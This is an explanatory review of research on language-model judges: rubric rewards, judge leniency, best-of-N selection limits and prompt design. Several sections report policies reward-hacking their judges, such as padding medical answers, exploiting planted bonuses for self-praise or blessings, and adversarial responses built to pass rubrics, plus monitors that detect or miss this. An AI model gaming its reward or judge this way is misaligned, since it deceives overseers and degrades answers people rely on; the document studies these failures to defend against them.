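Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 new credits that the whole panel rejected. They had a language model describe why the judge was wrong in each case, then sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

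| What the judge did | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a requirement as the whole | 36% | Names fever and a stiff neck as warning signs of meningitis | Names only fever |
| Treated something implied as if the response had stated it | 35% | Tells the patient not to drive after taking the tablets | Says that the tablets cause drowsiness |
| Accepted something related but less precise | 29% | Says to take iron tablets two hours apart from antacids | Says that iron can interact with other medicines |

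GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of kinds of leniency behind them was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy was getting more credit from existing kinds of leniency rather than from new ones.

The judges checked the whole rubric in one call. Long lists of rules can make judges more lenient, as the earlier experiment with 57 rules showed, but that doesn't seem to be the main cause here. When models graded each criterion separately on a sample of medical responses, their agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

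### When to stop training

Using three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write each of those responses with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)],

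with log-probabilities averaged per token. The gap is usually negative, because the policy is less likely to write these responses when it can't see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write that way unprompted.

This comparison makes sense because the policy does well when it can see the rubric. Even before training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric in view, compared with 0.25 without it.

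In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91–0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The method works, but its benefit was small by this measure.

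### What the rubric leaves out

Even if the judge applies a rubric correctly, the rubric may omit something important. To study this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

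On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel's rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but its ratings fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness, from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness and from 4.9 to 3.9 for overall quality. The self-internalization gap did not reflect these declines, because it measures progress towards the rubric. It kept improving until the end of both runs with the stronger judge.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to criteria that reward adding a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Less than 9% goes to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. During training, responses went from meeting 28% of the first group of criteria to meeting 43%, but from 52% to 50% of the second. They also became nearly three times as long. They contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Meeting more of the criteria that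 reward adding content had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false.

These are correlations, and the panel's instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer may also have favoured the original model. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, the same trained policy's overall quality fell much less, from 4.6 to 4.4.

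### Cheap points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation, that adding up criteria lets easy ones make up for a missed critical one. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Coverage, the score on each prompt's own detailed criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text.

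The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they turned into a reward:

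| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same sum, with half the maximum response length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness. Using a single score from a judge that read the original rubric did just as well, although rubrics were partly meant to replace single scores.

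Summing criteria can't fully explain the loss, since none of these methods recovered even 40% of the lost appropriateness. When the researchers merged each rubric into one group, leaving nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9. Missing criteria may account for part of the remaining loss.

The harm rubrics do also depends on the field and the judge. In creative writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a judge without a rubric isn't a reliable gold standard either.

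### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy summary. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. It uses the same remaining criteria for every response to a prompt, so the rewards in a GRPO group stay comparable. The method adds no judge calls.

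Suppose each criterion drops out with probability f. On average this only shrinks a response's lead over its group, and GRPO's scaling cancels the shrinkage. But it also adds noise to the lead, with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where δₖ is the difference between the response's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark. If a response leads by 4 points because of one criterion, the sum is 16. If it leads by 1 point on each of four criteria, the sum is 4. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for tricks that satisfy a single criterion than for broad improvements. The researchers offer this as the idea behind the method, not as a proven mechanism.

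They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies on separate benchmarks. These are Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

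Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In the science runs, the policy fell 16 points from its best score with dropout and 22 points without it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, if the developer could recognise the peak. In the medical runs, dropping 20–50% of the criteria helped, but dropping 60% hurt slightly. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did slightly worse than using the full rubric.

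Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. Dropping each copy independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because results varied between runs. It comes from the only setting with two runs of each method, where ordinary dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and block dropout averaged 25.1 and 25.9. The 3-point difference between the ordinary dropout runs also makes the 2-point medical gain in the table uncertain, but the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

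### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's omissions in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find and repair them before training. In one of their examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric gives full marks because it checks only the capital. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

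1. An attacking model writes a response that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect.
2. The judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request picked the better response 70.1% of the time. The best earlier method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1% with hardly any increase in the number of criteria. The gain depended on the attacker both writing actual responses and trying to exploit the rubric. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without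 trying to exploit the rubric.

Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small policies and tested each on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 32.4% with the best competing method and 33.6% with RubricArmor. These tests compare only finished policies, so they are at most indirect evidence that the policies gamed the repaired rubrics less.

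ImpossibleRubrics uses a similar attack to test models that write rubrics. Each task includes documents and asks for a conclusion that they can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. After a model writes a rubric for the task, Claude Opus 5 writes an answer to exploit it. The attack succeeds if a checker with a list of permitted and prohibited claims finds this answer dishonest, but the judge scores it at least as high as an honest one.

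One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contained no prevention trials. Because there were no trials, one criterion in the model-written rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%. That answer scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

On 150 such tasks, the attack succeeded against 8–26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. Rubrics based on the list of permitted and prohibited claims withstood it on all 45 of the hardest tasks, so good rubrics for these tasks are possible. An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. It lowered the attack's success rate on the same 45 tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

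The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the checker. When Qin and colleagues kept one set of rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, Opus 5 judged 33% of the attacks successful and GPT-5.6-sol judged 76% successful. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't, so the test shows that a rubric has a loophole but not whether a policy would find it during training.

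### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which biases a model learns to exploit first during training. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's rubric score for any response with a chosen feature, so they could track the score with and without the bonus. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on medical prompts from HealthBench and, separately, on instruction-following prompts. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

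For the first 60 steps, they also measured whether successful responses were more likely to show the feature. The table's odds ratio is the odds that a successful response shows the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful response.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
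| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | Certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

For both sets of prompts, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because training on good responses also reinforces those features. They suspect that the policy did not exploit the bonus in the other two runs because it rarely produced the feature. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training can reinforce only patterns the policy already produces.

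A loophole that takes longer to find can still do more damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 43.2 after training with a bias that rewarded blessings, and 36.1 with one that rewarded self-praise.

Because the researchers knew when exploitation began, they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that compares early and late responses in the training log, forms a hypothesis about the trick and searches for the step where it started. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It detected exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 16 steps in five of them. In the sixth, the format run, its estimate was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that read each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

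## Choosing among candidates with a judge

A judge can steer a trained model's output without changing the model's parameters. It can pick one of N finished candidates, rank possible next steps in a search, or supervise an agent live and decide whether the agent may stop or must keep working. The judge's mistakes limit how much the extra computation helps.

### The best-of-N ceiling

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each of N candidates, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the judge rejects every candidate, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. As before, s is the share of candidates that are correct, and the judge accepts a share q = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR of all candidates.

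The system succeeds if the judge accepts at least one candidate and the one drawn is correct. The probability of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability s·TPR/q, the share of approved work that is correct, and a random draw doesn't change that. So

success = (s·TPR / q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, while the first doesn't depend on N. So the probability that the pick is correct can't exceed the probability that an approved candidate is correct, however many candidates the policy produces. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the formula and extended it to candidates from several models.

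The web agent that Andrade and colleagues studied succeeded in 47% of its runs. Of the runs that the ordinary judge approved, 60% had succeeded, so its ceiling is 60%. Their improved judge, which describes what success should look like before it evaluates a run, approved 84% of successful runs instead of 90% and rejected 71% of failed runs instead of 47%. Its correct approvals made up 0.47 × 0.84 = 39.5% of all runs and its wrong approvals 0.53 × 0.29 = 15.4%, so its ceiling is 39.5/54.9, or about 72%.

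| Runs per task (N) | At least one run succeeds | Ordinary judge's pick succeeds | Improved judge's pick succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 42% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 57% |
| 4 | 92% | 60% | 69% |
| 8 | 99% | 60% | 72% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% | 72% |

When the agent makes four runs, at least one almost always succeeds, but the ordinary judge picks a failed run 40% of the time, and adding more runs improves this by less than one percentage point. The improved judge does slightly worse with a single run because it rejects more good work. Those rejections matter less with more runs, since another run usually succeeds.

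In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as the difference between the ceiling and the policy's own accuracy. In the example, it is 13 points for the ordinary judge and 25 for the improved one. To test the measure, they paired 12 small models as solvers with the same 12 as judges and had each solver retry until the judge accepted an answer, with at most ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

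In a wider comparison of 21 models, the gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues also suspect that recent reasoning models gain less from having their answers checked again because they already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

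The ceiling also means that extra attempts can't bring a weak model level with a strong one if the weak model's approved answers are right less often than the strong model's first answers. Stroebl and colleagues found weaker models in this position relative to GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with thorough hidden tests. The weaker models' programs were more likely than GPT-4o's to pass the original, less thorough tests while being wrong.

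### When some tasks are harder than others

The calculation assumes that every candidate is an independent draw, with the same chances of being correct and of being wrongly approved by the judge. In practice, a policy that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

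Differences in difficulty can also lower the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones, so 96% of approved programs are correct on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. With unlimited attempts, the system eventually submits a program for every task, so the ceiling is 0.58 × 96% + 0.42 × 37%, or about 72%. This is lower than the share of approved programs that are correct across all tasks, which is 84%.

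The first figure is too high because it counts approvals rather than tasks. Hard tasks produce 22% of the approvals on a first attempt but make up 42% of the final submissions. For the same reason, an approval after many rejections deserves less trust. In this model, 16% of the programs approved on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 63% of those approved on the fifth, when the task is almost certainly hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier, the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

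The judge's mistakes repeat too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Extra candidates don't help on a task where the judge accepts every wrong answer, while a single correct candidate is enough if it rejects them all. The 60% and 72% calculated for the web agent could therefore be off in either direction, although large differences in difficulty would make them too optimistic.

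*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested random choice among accepted candidates on real agent runs. The agents were given written instructions, or "skills", for 14 tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and software engineering. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. The researchers drew ten stored runs for each task, had each judge accept or reject them, and submitted one of the accepted runs at random. The table's first two columns of figures come from the judges' verdicts on 203 runs.

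| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Approved runs that succeeded | Success when choosing from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 25.8% | 29.5% |
| Agent judge | 67% | 26.6% | 33.9% |
| Agent judge, refined instructions | 46% | 32.4% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.2 accepted 47% of the successful runs and 51% of the failed ones, so its approvals didn't help identify successful runs, and having it choose from ten runs was no better than taking one. The agent judges, built on Sonnet 4.6, could open the files a run produced. Han and colleagues refined one judge's instructions using its mistakes on other tasks, which reduced the failed runs it accepted from 105 to 71. Without the refinement, that judge did best when choosing from five runs and got worse with more.

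The runs the refined judge picked succeeded much more often than the runs it approved overall, which couldn't happen if all tasks were alike. A few tasks with many wrong approvals probably lower the overall share of correct approvals, whereas the selection test weights every task equally. With only 14 tasks, the exact figures could easily change on another set.

Producing more candidates can also be harmful if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for no program, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4 points, all four models they plotted did best by stopping after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free, and with a high enough penalty it was better to make no attempts at all.

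The best number of attempts varies by case. Iyengar therefore measures a policy and its judge on a small labelled sample, then uses the formula to decide how many candidates to produce, which models to use, and how many times to run the judge. Across seven benchmarks, these plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

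### Picking the highest score

Most systems don't choose at random among accepted candidates. The judge scores every candidate and the system submits the one with the highest score. In this case Iyengar's formula for the success rate is

success = Σ_b (R_bᴺ − R_{b−1}ᴺ) × c_b,

where R_b is the share of candidates that score b or lower and c_b is the share of candidates with score b that are correct. The term in brackets is the probability that b is the highest score among the N candidates. With enough candidates, one of them always gets the highest possible score, so the ceiling is the share of *those* candidates that are correct.

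This can make the success rate rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a judge gives a score of 10 to 10% of candidates, of which 50% are correct, and a score of 9 to 40%, of which 70% are correct. The remaining half score lower, and 30% of them are correct. A single candidate succeeds 48% of the time. Choosing the best of four raises this to 61%, but choosing the best of 16 lowers it to 54%, and with more candidates it approaches 50%. The judge helps to avoid poor candidates, but it also gives its top score to many incorrect ones. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with reward models.

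### A judge that looks accurate but chooses badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with a trusted reference across a large set of responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests whether a judge with a reasonable correlation also chooses well among responses to the same prompt. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models of similar quality, and each response had a reference score. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response was selected, with ties broken at random.

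The measure of success was

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks).

A recovery of 0% means the judge chooses no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best response. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable, but its recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

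The correlation was misleading because most of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. A judge could give all four responses to a prompt the same score and still have a high correlation, as long as it gave higher scores on the prompts with better responses. But that judge couldn't make a best-of-N choice, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

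Ties also made the choice harder. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt got the same score. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more responses tied for the highest score 99% of the time. Landesberg gives an example of four responses whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and its expected quality is 0.74, the same as without a judge. Scoring each response five times and averaging reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

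Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall. The results also depend on which responses are tested. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt in the main dataset, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the original four apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all four candidates came from the same model, as they usually do in practice, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70 but its recovery was 2%.

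The same difference appears with coding agents, though it is smaller. Iyengar reports that a verifier's scores for proposed fixes to real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified separated correct fixes from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within a task. The verifier gave higher average scores on tasks that the agents solved more often, which raises the AUROC across all tasks but doesn't help in choosing among fixes for the same task.

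### Comparing candidates directly

With two candidates, asking the judge which response was better helped to break ties. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The judge could evidently distinguish many responses that it had scored equally. When the scores had tied but the reference preferred one response, direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict, which was right 78.5% of the time. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response.

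With four candidates, combining whatever comparisons were available for each prompt raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but few prompts had all six possible pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons instead of scoring candidates separately, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and token use more than doubled. These samples are small, but they suggest that comparisons may not help with four candidates even if they help with two.

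For agents that operate a computer, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) compares all the candidate runs at once. A model first turns each run's screenshots and actions into a short narrative of what every action changed. The judge then reads the narratives together and picks one run. This avoids ties, and the judge doesn't have to process hundreds of screenshots, but it always picks a winner, even when every run failed.

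### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou applied best-of-N selection to programming, using 120 recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and then judged them without seeing the tests. Zhou again measured the gap between approval and accuracy, using the hidden tests to determine which programs were correct.

Increasing the number of programs per problem from one to 16 raised the share of selected programs that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%, while the share the judge approved rose from about 47% to about 88%. The gap between approval and passing therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.588. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought that selection had nearly doubled the success rate.

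Approval has to rise as candidates are added, because the judge needs to approve only one of them. It would rise with a perfect judge too, but only because more problems would have a correct program to choose. The evidence against this judge is that success barely changed. In a separate test of the same model on these problems, about 46% of the programs it approved were correct, so the simple ceiling would have allowed a much larger gain. The model probably solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and selection can help only on problems with both correct and incorrect programs.

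A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap on the same programs to 0.378 at 16 candidates. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too much under a strict prompt and approved far too much under a lenient one. Zhou also had Ministral-3-8B choose among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 competition maths problems, and the gap there was 0.348.

Where answers are short enough to match exactly, as in competition maths, a system can submit the most common answer without using a judge. In Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the accuracy of this majority vote stayed near 43%, even with so many attempts that 98% of problems had at least one correct answer. But the vote needs nothing beyond the candidates, and a judge doesn't always beat it. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested models on questions about videos, no judge improved on the vote once the vote was right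 more than about 87% of the time. On one benchmark, the two judges tested did worse than the vote by 1.6 and 3.3 points. Programs and agent runs rarely match exactly, so a plain vote is seldom an option for them.

### Errors in the middle of a search

In best-of-N selection, the judge chooses among complete candidates, while in a search it also chooses which partial solutions to continue. If it discards the right partial solution early, even a perfect choice among the finished candidates can't recover it.

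*JET* (2026) separates the two effects. In its experiments, a judge guides a 40-round search that develops programs for agents. Some searches used a judge with a fixed rubric, and others used a judge that the researchers improved along the way. The fixed judge's choice from the programs found so far was worse than the best available one in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds. The programs chosen with the fixed judge earned an average true reward of 0.697, and perfect selection from the same programs would have raised this only to 0.705. Searches guided by the improved judge reached 0.780, so about 90% of that judge's advantage came from leading the search to better programs.

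Small error rates also compound when a search has many steps. If a judge keeps a correct path 95% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the path survives 20 steps only 36% of the time. One remedy is to let the search backtrack and revisit earlier choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that backtracking can limit how much the errors of an imperfect step-by-step judge grow, and can need exponentially less computation than simpler methods.

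### Sending an agent back to work

Andrade and colleagues tested whether better verdicts help agents. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the ordinary and the improved judge, and changed only the prompting procedure.

In the first test, the web agent could retry a task. After each attempt, the judge gave a verdict, and the agent wrote a reflection on the attempt and read it before trying again. When the benchmark's own scripts supplied the verdicts, the success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds, so the agent could learn from accurate feedback. The success rate quickly levelled off after minimal gains with the ordinary judge, but kept rising with the improved one, by up to 10.4 points. The ordinary judge approved about half of the failed attempts, and the agent then wrote its reflections on those attempts after being told they had succeeded.

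In the other tests, the judge supervised the agent as it worked. On VisualWebArena, the judge checked the agent's work whenever the agent declared the task finished. If the judge disagreed, it wrote feedback and the agent continued, up to a limit of 30 steps. On OSWorld, the judge checked progress every five steps because the agent often got into situations that were hard to recover from. In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to insert a frame into a base and then hang a tool on the frame. Every 20 time steps, the judge compared the first and latest images and could make the robot's control policy replan its movements.

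| Test | No judge | Ordinary judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, tasks completed | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld, tasks completed | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot, at least one of two stages completed | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| Robot, both stages completed | 24% | 16% | 32% |

A live judge can change the outcome only by objecting. When it approves a flawed run, the agent stops where it would have stopped anyway. On VisualWebArena, the ordinary judge approved flawed behaviour in 30% of tasks, and adding it increased token use by half for a gain of one point. The improved judge brought a gain of nine points, but total token use was 2.2 times that of the agent alone, partly because the agents it sent back had more work to do.

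Wrong objections did little harm. The improved judge objected to 7.4% of web tasks that the agent had already completed correctly. In most of these cases the agent checked its work and finished successfully, and the objection turned success into failure in only 0.8% of tasks. Objections also led to success in 10% of tasks that would otherwise have failed. A strict judge therefore does less harm in live supervision than in a single best-of-N choice, where rejecting the only good candidate loses it. This holds only if the agent can safely continue. If it has already sent a payment, an unnecessary second attempt could do real damage.

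With the robot, the ordinary judge led to more runs getting through at least one stage, but the share completing both fell from 24% to 16%. Andrade and colleagues attribute the fall to over-approval, since the judge rarely called for a new plan when the second stage was going wrong. The improved judge raised the share to 32%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, however, so both changes from 24% are differences of only four runs and could be due to chance.

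## Changing what the judge is asked

Andrade and colleagues raised their judge's TNR on web runs by 24 points by changing only the prompts. Few prompt changes do this much, and most make a judge stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling good work from bad. Youden's index (TPR − FPR) helps distinguish a real improvement from a change in strictness, because it doesn't improve when a judge rejects more of everything.

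### Rewording, reordering and rescaling

Developers have tried many changes to judges' prompts, usually to correct a particular bias:

| Change | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|
| Show two candidates in both orders | Position bias |
| Shuffle or reverse the list of criteria | A preference for options in a certain place |
| Reword the instructions or labels | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Change the number of labels or the range of scores | Scores that bunch together or differ from human ratings |
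| Ask for reasoning before the verdict | Overlooked errors in the candidate's reasoning |
| Remove names, dates and earlier scores | Deference to authority, a preference for recent work, anchoring |

Swapping the order of the candidates goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that made language-model judges popular. The swap shows when a verdict depends on the order, but it doesn't make the judge less biased. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticizes the method for doubling the computation without making the judge more reliable.

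Asking a judge for reasoning targets what *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls fallacy oversight, where a judge looks only at the final result and ignores faulty steps. Reasoning has a mixed effect on position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how much judges' scores changed when two responses swapped places, and found that very large changes were rarer without reasoning, even in cases where the average change was bigger.

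The best range of scores depends on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several ranges on six benchmarks and found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The models' ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 than on coarser ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average (after conversion to a seven-point scale), probably because they treated zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

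Irrelevant information in the prompt can shift verdicts too, and a warning may not be enough to stop it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included a randomly chosen low score presented as an earlier evaluation. After a warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but its presence still lowered the judges' scores.

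Judges' explanations don't reliably reveal such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled one response as written by an expert and the other as of unknown origin, then swapped the labels. The swap caused an 18-percentage-point change in how often judges picked the first response, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels.

Telling a judge to expect failure, as a way to counter over-approval, may lead it to reject good work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted notes into the prompts of judges that inspect agents' work. Notes that asserted a verdict swayed the judges far more than notes that only asked them to check for a problem, especially if the assertion was firm and came from a supposed expert. On four of five datasets, asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than asserting success did.

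### Twenty-eight scoring templates

Andrade and colleagues tested whether such changes reduce over-approval. They wrote 28 scoring templates, including labels, numerical scores, true-or-false statements and multiple-choice questions, some with reworded or reordered criteria. They also told the judge not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong.

Across the templates, the judge called 70% of the runs successes on average, while the benchmark's scripts counted 57%. Verbal labels gave slightly more balanced verdicts than numbers. Some templates had an "uncertain" option, but the judge rarely used it, even on ambiguous runs. With only two labels, the judge called about 72% of the runs successes. A label for partial success helped somewhat, but using more than three levels didn't help further.

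For the web runs, the study also gives TPR and TNR for several versions of the prompt, from which Youden's index follows:

| Version | TPR | TNR | TPR − FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 91% | 44% | 35 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 90% | 47% | 37 |
| Reasoning, then verdict, with only two labels | 90% | 36% | 26 |
| Criteria for each type of task | 83% | 53% | 36 |
| Model's extended reasoning mode | 90% | 55% | 45 |

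Asking for reasoning raised TNR by only three points. Andrade and colleagues explain the small gain by showing that judges often write reasoning that justifies the flawed run, as they did for the agent that never compared prices.

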